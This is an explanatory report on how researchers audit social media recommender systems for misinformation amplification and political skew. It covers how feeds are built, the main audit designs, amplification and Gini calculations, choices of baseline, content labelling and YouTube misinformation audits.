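# Audits of social media recommender systems for misinformation amplification and political bias

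## What recommender systems do and what it means to audit one

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts or videos a platform shows each user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023) all use one because people upload far more than anyone could look at. YouTube alone receives 500 hours of video a minute, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023). A recommender system produces an algorithmic feed, such as "For You" on X or TikTok. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

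People have worried for years about what these systems promote. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, mentions harmful content on YouTube, Facebook and TikTok, reports of COVID-19 misinformation, and the alarm that followed the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. Political complaints come from both sides. Many conservatives felt that Twitter restricted their reach under its co-founder Jack Dorsey, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, while critics of its present owner, Elon Musk, accuse him of boosting himself and his allies. Schneider (2025), in *Can't Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*, an article on the conservative site NewsBusters, complained that X was still favouring Democratic members of Congress under Musk. These complaints show little more than distrust, so researchers check them with audits, which are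 systematic tests of a system's outputs under known inputs.

### How a feed is built

A social media platform runs many recommendation algorithms. Meßmer and Degeling point out that YouTube's homepage, search, autoplay and short-video section are separate products, each with its own way of recommending. The steps behind a main feed are similar across platforms, though, and X's are unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code.

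The system first gathers candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version, which gathered roughly 1,500 posts for each feed request. About half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest were "out-of-network" posts from accounts the user did not follow. According to the description that accompanies X's newer code (X, 2026), the system finds out-of-network posts with two neural networks. One turns the user's features and past activity into a list of numbers, the other does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

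X's model then estimates, for every remaining candidate, the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost, click, linger on it or follow its author, and the probability that the user will mute, block or report. Other platforms predict other things, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It stopped ranking by click rates in 2012 because they rewarded misleading thumbnails. TikTok gives great weight to whether people watch a video to the end. All of these are forms of engagement, which Narayanan defines as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. Companies use engagement as a stand-in for long-term goals, such as users who keep coming back, and its great advantage is that they can measure it for every post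 they show. The predictions are weak for any one person, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, but they work in the aggregate.

The system then combines the predictions into one score, usually a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is the weight the company gives that action. X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, post A has a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a retweet and 10% of a like, so it scores 0.27 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.33. Post B has chances of 0.5%, 3% and 30% for the same actions and scores about 0.25, so A ranks higher. In weights that X published in August 2026, a reply counts for only 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, A would fall to 0.16 and rank below B, at about 0.21. But when Li and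 Gao applied the new weights in their own reconstruction of X's system, the order of posts hardly changed.

The weights reflect the company's judgement of how much each reaction should count, and they are hard to set well. In 2018 Facebook weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. After its staff realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that keeping the comment weight high also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents do not show whether it did. Companies also change the weights often, so an audit describes a system as it stood in a particular week. Twitter had already changed its published file once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute published *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell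 Us?*

Finally, the system adjusts the scores, sorts the posts and filters the results. X, for example, lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts those of out-of-network posts, and removes spam and violent material from the top-ranked posts. Platforms may also demote a post, which means showing it to fewer people without deleting it. Small demotions can have large effects. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in the chance that users saw a post made little difference to its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. Reach varies so much that authors cannot easily tell demotion from bad luck, and some wrongly conclude that a platform is suppressing them. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that in August 2026 X began testing a tool that shows users any labels limiting their posts' visibility.

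### The feedback loop

The system records everything a user does with the feed, such as liking a post, replying or watching for a few extra seconds, and uses that record to pick and score the next batch of posts. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Each user's behavior also affects what others see, because the system predicts one person's reaction from the reactions of similar people to similar posts. TikTok shows a new video to a small group first, and their reactions help determine who else sees it.

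A record of what users do doesn't show why they do it. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the content of each user's "For You" and "Following" feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in "For You" than posts that matched them. The researchers' explanation, in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), is that people often engage with posts because they disagree with them, and the system treats an angry reply as interest and shows them more such posts.

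Both the user, who chose to reply, and the company, which chose to count a reply as worth more than a like, helped produce such a feed. Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to blame only one, because many of the ills people attribute to algorithms or to human nature arise from the interaction of the two. In his view, researchers are not close to observing the whole feedback loop between users and algorithms. Switching the recommender system off does not cleanly measure the user's own taste either, since some of the accounts a person follows may be ones the system suggested months earlier.

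A feed without recommendations doesn't guarantee political variety either. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) compared algorithmic and chronological feeds from the same Twitter users in February 2023. Users on the same political side were more likely to see the same accounts in their chronological feeds than in their algorithmic ones. Their choices of whom to follow had sorted them more than the algorithm did.

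Three terms recur in this debate. A filter bubble is the narrow selection of information a user gets when a system filters content by predicting what that user wants. An echo chamber is a setting where people mostly hear views they already share, whether because of a system or their own choice of company. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations that leads a user step by step towards narrower or more extreme material. The sorting in the chronological feeds looks like a mild echo chamber, but it is not evidence of a filter bubble. That comparison could not reveal a rabbit hole, because finding one requires following the same account over time.

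### From housing audits to five designs

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords, according to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). In a well-known variant, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", so that a gap in replies measures the effect of the name. The employers have not consented and lose time on fictitious applicants, but scholars have accepted this because the evidence is important and hard to get any other way.

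Sandvig and colleagues argued that researchers should audit online platforms as they had audited housing. One large difference is that a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords, none of them important individually, while an audit of Google or YouTube targets one company, which can resist it. Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for platform audits.

In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and examine it. US regulators set a precedent in 1984, when they ordered airline reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each. American Airlines' system, SABRE, had listed the airline's own flights first. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would be enough today, since what a system does depends on the data it receives as well as on its instructions. Even expert programmers could not agree on what the published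 part of Reddit's ranking code did, and publishing code also helps spammers.

A user survey, which Sandvig and colleagues called a "noninvasive user audit", relies on what people report or record about their ordinary use. It captures real behaviour without disturbing the platform. But memory is unreliable, the sample has to include enough people from every relevant group, and without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused a difference. Sandvig and colleagues suggested using browser plug-ins and screenshots to compensate for unreliable memory. This is close to what researchers now call data donation, in which users give them records of what they saw or did.

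A scraping audit uses a script that sends a platform repeated requests and stores the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix this way. Scraping works well for public information but less well for personalised feeds, because the script does not act like a user. It may also break a platform's terms of service or American computer-crime law.

Audits that use sock puppets, accounts that researchers operate to imitate users, are the closest to the résumé test. Two accounts can be alike in everything except, for example, the politicians they follow, so any difference in their feeds has few other explanations. But these audits are less realistic. A recommender system draws on what large numbers of people have preferred, and critics whom Efstratiou and colleagues cite object that a test without real user behaviour cannot separate the system's own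 contribution from those preferences. Sock puppets also give the platform false data and carry the same legal risks as scraping.

The crowdsourced audit replaces the scripts with people, paid or volunteer, who carry out set tasks and save what they see. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five designs, largely because it carries less legal risk than using a program to impersonate a person. They expected legal trouble to rule out sock puppets in most important cases, but sock-puppet studies multiplied, first on YouTube, where the company's interface for outside software used to make them easy, and later on X, where one team ran 120 accounts during the 2024 US presidential election. Some of the same researchers returned to the method in *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a long review which stresses that the content under study keeps changing,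 a difficulty for every audit design.

### Experiments on real users

A platform can also change the feed itself for randomly chosen users. Twitter gave about two million users a chronological feed, and academics worked with the company on the analysis, which Huszár and colleagues published in 2022. Guess and colleagues (2023) reported a similar switch on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Random assignment makes the comparison strong, but outside researchers normally need the company's cooperation to use it.

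Outside researchers have found a partial way around this. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023, without Twitter's involvement. They collected the first ten tweets each user would have seen in the algorithmic feed and the first ten in a chronological one, then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet. This design measures people's reactions to the two feeds at one moment, not the effects of using either for months. Because 77% of the participants leaned left, Efstratiou and colleagues, who reused the data for the comparison of feeds above, matched left- and right-leaning participants before drawing political conclusions.

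### What a system shows, why, and with what effect

The claim "X favours the right" combines three questions: what the recommender system shows, why it shows it, and how this affects people. Evidence on one of them settles little about the others.

An audit of outputs can show what a recommender system presents to users. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) combined sock puppets with the public posts of 436 German politicians and found that the "For You" feed over-represented the parties at the two ends of the political spectrum. Its conclusion about why this happened was much less definite. Posts from those parties may attract more likes and retweets, but unknown factors connected with party also played a part.

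Efstratiou and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithmic feed gave right-leaning accounts more visibility than others, whichever party the reader supported. The advantage disappeared once they controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it had a verification badge, and whether Musk, the platform's owner, replied to it or retweeted it. They concluded that the system was probably rewarding behaviour and Musk's attention, and not necessarily political affiliation itself. This finding is correlational, and readers still saw more of right-leaning accounts whatever the cause. Attention from a politically active owner may also not be a neutral explanation.

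Sometimes the cause is a mistake. In July 2026, MediaPost reported in *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* that X had repaired a fault that may have been filling feeds with out-of-network content. In other cases, the cause remains unclear, as with Epstein and colleagues' finding that X served more infuriating posts to Democrats, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

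Researchers who want to know how a feed affects people have to measure the people themselves, because exposure can change without changing opinion. In a Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues (2023), cited by Li and Gao, reducing the like-minded content in users' feeds did not measurably change their attitudes. Narayanan explains that even a good experiment of this kind can miss some harms. It compares users who received a change with users who did not, which assumes that one group's experience does not affect the other. If a feed damages an election or the standing of the press, it harms both groups alike, and the comparison will not detect it.

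## How amplification, political skew and unequal exposure are calculated

Most audits compare the rate at which a certain kind of content appears in the algorithmic feed with its rate in another feed, the baseline. Researchers can report the difference as a percentage or in percentage points, and the two can give very different impressions of the same feed.

### Amplification and lift

Let r₁ be the share of posts of some kind in the algorithmic feed and r₀ their share in the baseline. Then:

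amplification = (r₁ / r₀ − 1) × 100%

algorithmic lift = r₁ − r₀

Suppose a user's chronological feed has 30 conservative posts out of 200, and the algorithmic feed has 37 out of 200. The rates are 15% and 18.5%, so amplification (the relative increase) is 23.3% and lift (the difference) is 3.5 percentage points. In the same two feeds, toxic posts rise from 4 to 8, or from 2% to 4%, so their amplification is 100% and their lift is 2 points. Amplification is higher for toxic posts, even though the algorithmic feed adds four of them and seven conservative posts.

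Rare content needs both the percentage change and the difference in percentage points because a small base makes the percentage large and unstable. If the chronological feed had 5 toxic posts instead of 4, their amplification would drop from 100% to 60%. One more conservative post in that feed would lower conservative amplification only from 23.3% to 19.4%. With no toxic posts in the chronological feed, toxic amplification would be undefined because the calculation would divide by zero. But a lift of 2 points alone doesn't show that exposure to toxic posts doubled.

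*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) uses both measures. In the study, AI agents ran accounts on X after the 2024 US election. Amplification was calculated from averages over all accounts, while lift was used for single accounts on single days, when the chronological feed often had no toxic posts. Toxic posts had the highest amplification, 39.2%, but from a base of 3.9%, so they gained about 1.5 percentage points. Political posts rose by only 14.2%, but from a base of 38%, so they gained about 5.4 points. The amplification estimate for toxic posts was also much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.4% to 69.7%.

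*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) introduced the amplification ratio for an experiment on Twitter's users, counting people instead of posts. In this version, a ratio of 50% means a user with the algorithmic feed is 50% more likely to see at least one tweet from the set under study, and 200% means the set reaches three times the audience.

When amplification is calculated from the number of people reached, a group's amplification can differ from that of its members because their audiences may overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and every politician reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the algorithmic one, an amplification of 100%. In the chronological feed no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 200 people. If the algorithmic feed shows party A's politicians to separate audiences, the party reaches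 400 people and its amplification is also 100%. If it shows both of party B's politicians to the same 200 people, party B's amplification is zero. Huszár and colleagues found this kind of discrepancy in their own data, where parties differed in amplification as groups but individual politicians' amplification had no statistically significant link to their party.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as seeing a post. Huszár and colleagues required half of the tweet to be on screen for half a second, while Morosini and colleagues counted every post that loaded while an agent was browsing. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 simulated accounts on X and gave tweets less weight the further down the feed they appeared. In a feed of 500, the first tweet counts almost fully, the 100th counts for about 0.3 and the 200th for about 0.09. They chose this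 curve so that the top fifth of the feed gets 70% of the attention, a figure they took from research on how views are spread among an account's TikTok and YouTube videos. That research concerns which videos become popular, not how far people scroll, so the weights are partly a guess.

### Choosing a baseline

Every amplification figure is relative to a baseline. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) think the term "amplification" is too ambiguous to use in law, partly because no baseline is obviously the natural one. Auditors of political content have used or proposed at least five baselines.

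| Baseline | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | How a user's exposure changes when the user switches feeds |
| Fresh account that follows nobody | How the feed changes once the system knows something about the user |
| Account that follows a politically balanced set of accounts | How the feed changes when a user follows mostly one side |
| Supply of content on the platform | Whether a side gets more exposure than its share of the content |
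| Engagement alone | Whether a side gets more exposure than its likes and views predict |

The chronological feed is the most common baseline, since the same user can look at both it and the algorithmic feed. But it rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam, as Stray and colleagues point out, and on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new item would be useless. Auditors also have to check that the feed is still chronological. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 article by Hutchinson titled *X now algorithmically ranks posts in following feed*.

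Because the system suggested some of the accounts that people follow, its past favouritism can also carry over into this baseline. *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023), by Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich for the Knight First Amendment Institute, shows this by simulating 100 accounts with the same range of interests and a ranking system that favoured some of them without good reason. Users followed each account they were shown with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one showed no amplification, however strong the favouritism, because the favoured accounts had gained so many extra followers that the chronological feed was just as biased. When the earlier rounds had been fair, strong favouritism showed up correctly, as about four times the exposure. When the early favouritism was strong but the later favouritism weak, the favoured accounts appeared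 to be at a disadvantage. Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the size of the error on a real platform could be quite different.

The chronological feed contains no out-of-network posts, so it offers no like-for-like comparison for them. If 100 of the 200 posts in the algorithmic feed come from followed accounts and 15 of those are conservative, that is the same 15% as in the chronological feed, and the other 22 of the 37 conservative posts are out-of-network. In that case the system has not favoured conservatives among the accounts this user follows, and the whole 23.3% comes from posts that could never have appeared in the baseline. The figure still correctly measures what changes when the user switches feeds, which is how Morosini and colleagues interpret theirs, but it does not isolate the effect of ranking.

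Ye and colleagues compared partisan accounts with accounts that followed a balanced mix because they wanted to study out-of-network posts, which made up 56% to 62% of what their accounts saw if they followed anyone. This method requires researchers to decide what counts as balanced, and following equal numbers of accounts on each side does not guarantee equal numbers of posts. The baseline also misses any bias that affects all accounts equally. If X added the same ten percentage points of right-leaning content to every feed, the difference between a partisan account and a balanced one would stay the same. A smaller problem is that Ye and colleagues add 1 to both exposure figures before dividing, which avoids division by zero but shrinks the results for authors who rarely appear. If an author goes from 0.1 to 0.3 weighted appearances per 1,000 tweets, their exposure has tripled, but the formula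 gives an amplification of 18%.

Fresh accounts help detect bias that affects everyone, because they show what the system recommends before it has data on the user's politics. But they are not blank, because X made each new account choose at least three interests, which Ye and colleagues picked at random. Location or trending topics may also still affect what the system recommends. Reporting a fresh account's feed is more informative than subtracting it from other feeds, since subtraction removes any bias they share.

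The supply of content matters because a system that picked videos at random would still show more of whatever people upload most. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), the preprint of a large TikTok audit, identifies 75 Republican-aligned channels and 56 Democratic-aligned ones. If every channel had an equal chance of being recommended, 57% of partisan recommendations would be Republican without any favouritism. But the number of channels is a poor measure of supply. Among the 50 largest on each side, the Republican channels had published fewer videos, although they had more followers and likes. The researchers also found these channels largely through videos that TikTok had recommended to their accounts, so the recommender they were auditing had influenced the estimate. The published version, *Systematic partisan content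 skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), does not rule out that supply explains the skew.

The engagement baseline assumes a simple system that distributes exposure according to visible reactions. Suppose each side posts 100 videos, and Republican videos average 1,200 likes while Democratic ones average 800. A system that allotted exposure in proportion to likes would give Republicans 60%. If they actually get 65%, likes don't explain the other 5 points. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models of this general kind. Such a baseline is useful for testing whether engagement explains a skew, but it isn't neutral. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement, so an engagement baseline already gives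 toxic videos extra exposure. The likes also depend on whom TikTok showed the videos to earlier.

For plainly harmful content, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see it instead of comparing exposure with a baseline. If a feed shows someone a violent threat, it hardly matters whether another feed would have shown it too.

### Congeniality and political skew

A feed is congenial if it shows each side its own views. It has a political skew if it favours one side among all users. Conservatives would see mostly conservative posts in both cases, so an audit has to include users from both sides. In this invented example, the figures are shares of all the posts in each group's feed:

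| | Left-leaning posts | Right-leaning posts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users | 24% | 16% |
| Right-leaning users | 8% | 32% |

Co-partisan content averages 28% (the mean of 24% and 32%) and cross-partisan content averages 12% (the mean of 16% and 8%). The difference, 16 points, measures congeniality. Skew is measured by comparing the columns. Right-leaning posts average 24% across the two groups and left-leaning posts 16%, so the feed is skewed to the right by 8 points. If posts from a group's own side made up 30% of its feed and posts from the other side 10%, for both groups, congeniality would be 20 points and skew zero. If both groups' feeds were 10% left-leaning and 30% right-leaning posts, congeniality would be zero and the feed would be skewed to the right by 20 points.

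Ibrahim and colleagues look for skew in two gaps. Right-leaning users get more co-partisan content than left-leaning users do, and left-leaning users get more cross-partisan content than right-leaning users do. Both gaps are 8 points in the table. They count an attack on one party as content that favours the other. They also distinguish three patterns. In symmetric polarization, the feed becomes more co-partisan for both sides equally. In asymmetric polarization, this happens much more for one side. In partisan bias, the feed moves everybody towards the same party.

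They also score each account from −1, if all its partisan videos are Democratic-aligned, to +1, if all are Republican-aligned. In the table, left-leaning users would score −0.2 and right-leaning users +0.6. Subtracting the left-leaning score from the right-leaning one gives 0.8, which measures congeniality, or how far apart the groups are, while adding the two scores gives 0.4, which measures skew. Ibrahim and colleagues describe their skew as a subtraction, but they report that it held steady while the two groups moved apart. That is consistent with comparing each group's distance from zero, which is equivalent to adding the signed scores.

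One side's posts may make up more of a feed because the system favors them or because that side posts more. Comparing each group's recommended feed with its chronological feed helps separate these causes. On X, Morosini and colleagues found that amplification of right-leaning posts was 22.3% for left-leaning agents and 24.5% for right-leaning ones. If the system were favoring posts that matched each agent's politics, those figures would be far apart, so this looks like political skew.

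### Unequal exposure among authors

A feed can be politically even and still give nearly all its attention to a few authors. Researchers measure this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when every author gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when one author gets everything:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Eᵢ − Eⱼ| / (2n²Ē)

Here Eᵢ and Eⱼ are the exposures of two authors, n is the number of authors and Ē is their average exposure. If four authors' posts appear 1, 1, 2 and 6 times, the differences within the six possible pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which add up to 16. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 32. The average exposure is 2.5, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5 = 80, and G is 32/80 = 0.4.

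Ye and colleagues found an average coefficient above 0.45 for out-of-network authors on X in all their groups of accounts. It was highest for right-leaning accounts and lowest for accounts that followed nobody. They included only authors who appeared in a feed at least once, as auditors without the platform's data usually must. Leaving out authors with no exposure can make the coefficient much lower. Adding two such authors to the example raises it from 0.4 to 0.6.

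Some inequality would exist under any system, because some posts are better than others. *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (2014) describes an experiment in which people recommended stories shown in different orders. Votes were unequal even when the order was random, and much more unequal when everyone saw the stories in the same fixed order. So a Gini coefficient needs a baseline too. It also doesn't measure political skew, since it would still be 0.4 if the author with six appearances switched parties.

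### How researchers label content

All these calculations depend on someone deciding which posts are conservative, toxic or false. One quick method is to use ratings from AllSides or Ad Fontes Media, which rate the political lean of American news outlets. This method can label millions of links at once, but it gives every article the label of its publisher. The two sets of ratings also differ, mostly on outlets on the left, which Ad Fontes tends to place nearer the centre. When Huszár and colleagues used AllSides, amplification was only marginally higher for the partisan right than for the partisan left. With Ad Fontes, the partisan left had notably low amplification, at 10.5%.

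To find misinformation, researchers can match posts to claims that fact-checkers have already judged false. This gives them a definite standard, but fact-checkers can examine only a small part of what people post, and their choices affect the result. The method misses false claims that nobody has checked, and it may count a post that debunks a false claim as misinformation because the post matches the claim. Stray and colleagues note that a category such as "health misinformation" is hard to define precisely, and that measuring its amplification would mean classifying every item on the platform.

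Keywords and hashtags can be a worse guide to political leaning. In the TikTok preprint, "#trump" and "#donaldtrump" were among the six hashtags that Democratic-aligned channels used most. People who read the posts can avoid that mistake, but they are slow and have their own political views, so many audits now use people mainly to check a computer's labels. Morosini and colleagues checked their computer's labels against 200 hand-labelled tweets. Left-leaning tweets made up 6.5% of their chronological feeds, so a random sample of 200 would contain about 13, too few to estimate the error rate for left-leaning content precisely.

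Language models can read far more than people can. Ibrahim and colleagues used three of them to label the political stance of each video that had an English transcript, which was 22.8% of the unique videos in their data. They kept the majority label, which existed for 89.4% of the labelled videos. A majority vote corrects mistakes that one model makes alone, but not mistakes that the models share. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), 67.5% of a set of tweets about abortion opposed it, but one model put the share at 27.9% and two others put it at 43.9%, because all three tended to label strong opposition as neutral. Party names may also influence the labels. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) argues that models use such political cues when they evaluate a statement.

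Errors like these can make a balanced feed look skewed. Suppose a chronological feed and an algorithmic feed each contain 200 posts. The chronological feed has 20 posts from the left and 20 from the right, and the algorithmic feed has 30 from each, so true amplification is 50% for both sides. If the labelling model correctly identifies 90% of right-leaning posts but only 60% of left-leaning ones, and labels the rest neutral, the algorithmic feed will appear to have 27 right-leaning posts and 18 left-leaning ones, a false skew to the right. Measured lift is also wrong, at 4.5 points for the right and 3 for the left instead of 5 for both. Measured amplification is still correct in this example, because the counts rise by 50% for both sides, from 18 to 27 for the right and from 12 to 18 for the left.

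It no longer holds if the model also mistakes 5% of neutral posts for right-leaning ones. That adds 8 posts to the chronological count and 7 to the algorithmic count, so right-leaning posts appear to rise from 26 to 34, an increase of 30.8%, compared with 50% for left-leaning posts. An audit using these labels would wrongly conclude both that the feed contains more right-leaning content and that the system amplifies left-leaning content more.

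*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) recommends using hand-labelled posts to test for systematic errors and then correcting the estimates. In the simpler version of the example, an auditor who knew the two recognition rates could divide 27 by 0.9 and 18 by 0.6 and get 30 both times. The correction depends on the accuracy of the hand labels, and the auditor needs enough of them from each side to estimate the two rates separately.

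## Simulated accounts that test for misinformation

Researchers usually test for misinformation by having sock puppet accounts watch misleading videos or follow people who may share false claims, then measuring how much misleading content the system offers. These audits have found that an account's viewing history can increase the misinformation in its recommendations, but the effect varies widely by topic.

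### The steps of an audit

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether watching conspiracy videos makes YouTube recommend more of them, and whether watching debunking videos afterwards undoes the effect. The March 2021 audit covered five topics: the 9/11 attacks, the moon landing, the flat earth, vaccines and "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft trails contain dangerous chemicals).

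The researchers first created accounts that were as alike as possible. Each had a common American surname, a unisex first name, the same date of birth and no stated gender, and all connected from Northern Virginia. Before an account watched anything, a script saved its homepage and the results of five searches, such as "9/11 conspiracy".

To give the account a history, the script then played 40 popular videos that promoted the conspiracy theory, in random order and for up to 30 minutes each, followed by 40 that debunked it. The researchers chose 40 because in a trial the effect sometimes appeared after 20 videos and sometimes took 30 or more. In the same trial, runs with identical instructions shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so the researchers ran each topic ten times, for a total of 50 runs. They used only videos with at least 1,000 views, so that their own views would do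 little to promote misinformation.

After each video, the script saved the homepage and the 20 recommendations beside the video. After every second video, it repeated the searches, waiting 20 minutes after each one because earlier research had found that a search can influence another made within about 11 minutes.

The runs collected 17,405 different videos, too many to label by hand. The researchers labelled all the search results, but only those recommendations that appeared beside the first two videos of a run and the last two of each phase. This left 2,914 videos to watch. A video scored +1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked or mocked it, and 0 if it was neutral or unrelated. To check their consistency, the researchers relabelled videos from an earlier audit. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 among the researchers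 and 0.69 between them and the earlier labellers.

For recommendations, they averaged the labels. For search results, they used a score that gives more weight to results near the top of the page:

score = Σᵣ xᵣ(n − r + 1) / (n(n + 1)/2)

Here xᵣ is the label of the result at rank r, and n is the number of results. If a search returns a promoting video first, a neutral one second and a debunking one third, the score is (3 + 0 − 1)/6 = 0.33, whereas the unweighted average of the labels is zero.

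The last step is the comparison. Tomlein and colleagues compared each topic's scores at three points in the run, so the start served as the baseline. They had no separate accounts that watched neutral videos in the same weeks, which would have helped to rule out a change in YouTube itself. The runs for each topic took only about five days, though, so that risk was fairly small. These were the average scores for the top ten recommendations:

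| Topic | Start | After promoting videos | After debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

The rise after the promoting videos was statistically significant only for 9/11 and vaccines. For 9/11, the share of recommendations that promoted misinformation rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines, it rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero. The moon-landing score moved in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected, though not significantly. Search results showed no bubble on any topic.

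The fall at the end is harder to interpret than the rise. The labelled recommendations appeared beside conspiracy videos at the start and in the middle of the run, but beside debunking videos at the end. YouTube may just have been matching its recommendations to the video on the screen, in which case the account's profile had changed less than the scores suggest. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, which extended the analysis, Srba and colleagues (2023) found that the bubble effect dropped suddenly once the debunking videos began. They too thought that context mattered a great deal.

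They also trained a classifier on the hand-labelled videos and used it to label the rest. Its accuracy was 82%, but about 70% of the hand-labelled videos were neutral or unrelated to misinformation, so calling every video neutral would have been about 70% accurate on the same mix.

### What other YouTube audits found

Tomlein and colleagues modelled their work on *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020), a mid-2019 audit that covered the same five topics. A shorter workshop paper, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), describes more than 150 Google accounts of different ages, genders and locations. Some only ran searches. Others first watched 20 videos that all promoted a conspiracy theory, all debunked it or all took no side, which gave the audit the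 comparison groups that Tomlein and colleagues lacked.

Age, gender and location did not significantly affect the search results of new accounts. Accounts with a viewing history showed scattered differences, mostly with male accounts receiving more misinformation than female ones. But Juneja and Mitra tested many combinations of topic, history and type of recommendation, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

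They concluded that watching conspiracy videos led to more recommendations for them on every topic except vaccines, but their detailed results are less uniform. Accounts that had watched videos promoting the flat earth theory got less misinformation in their top five recommendations than the other two groups, but more in the "Up Next" slot than accounts that had watched debunking videos. YouTube recommended more debunking videos to accounts with an anti-vaccine history, which Juneja and Mitra attributed to the platform's efforts to recommend fewer anti-vaccine videos. However, those accounts also got more anti-vaccine videos in their search results.

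Because the two audits were so similar, Tomlein and colleagues could check whether YouTube had improved by 2021, as expected from its promises. They found no overall improvement. The top recommendations on vaccines had become worse, with the share debunking misinformation falling from 29% to 9% and the share promoting it rising from 1% to 8%, while those on the moon landing had improved. The researchers suspected that much of the change came from what people were uploading. COVID-19 had altered the supply of vaccine videos, and a new Lana Del Rey song with "Chemtrails" in its title had appeared in the results.

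In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 sock puppets. None was signed in to a Google account, so YouTube could recognise them only by the data it stored in their browsers. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left to very right. It then started from one of those videos and followed YouTube's "up next" recommendations for up to 20 steps.

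The researchers checked the recommendations against existing lists of "problematic" channels. These channels supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, yet 36.1% of the sock puppets encountered at least one of them. This share was highest, at 40%, for the very-right accounts. So many accounts encountered one because the trails were long. An account with a 2% chance of encountering such a channel at each of 20 steps has a 33% chance of encountering at least one.

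However, "problematic" is broader than misinformation. The lists include socialist channels as well as QAnon ones, and a listed channel does not make false claims in every video. The lists also covered fewer of the channels that appeared late in the trails, so the true share there may have been higher. The videos hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average score of the very-right videos that the very-right accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79.

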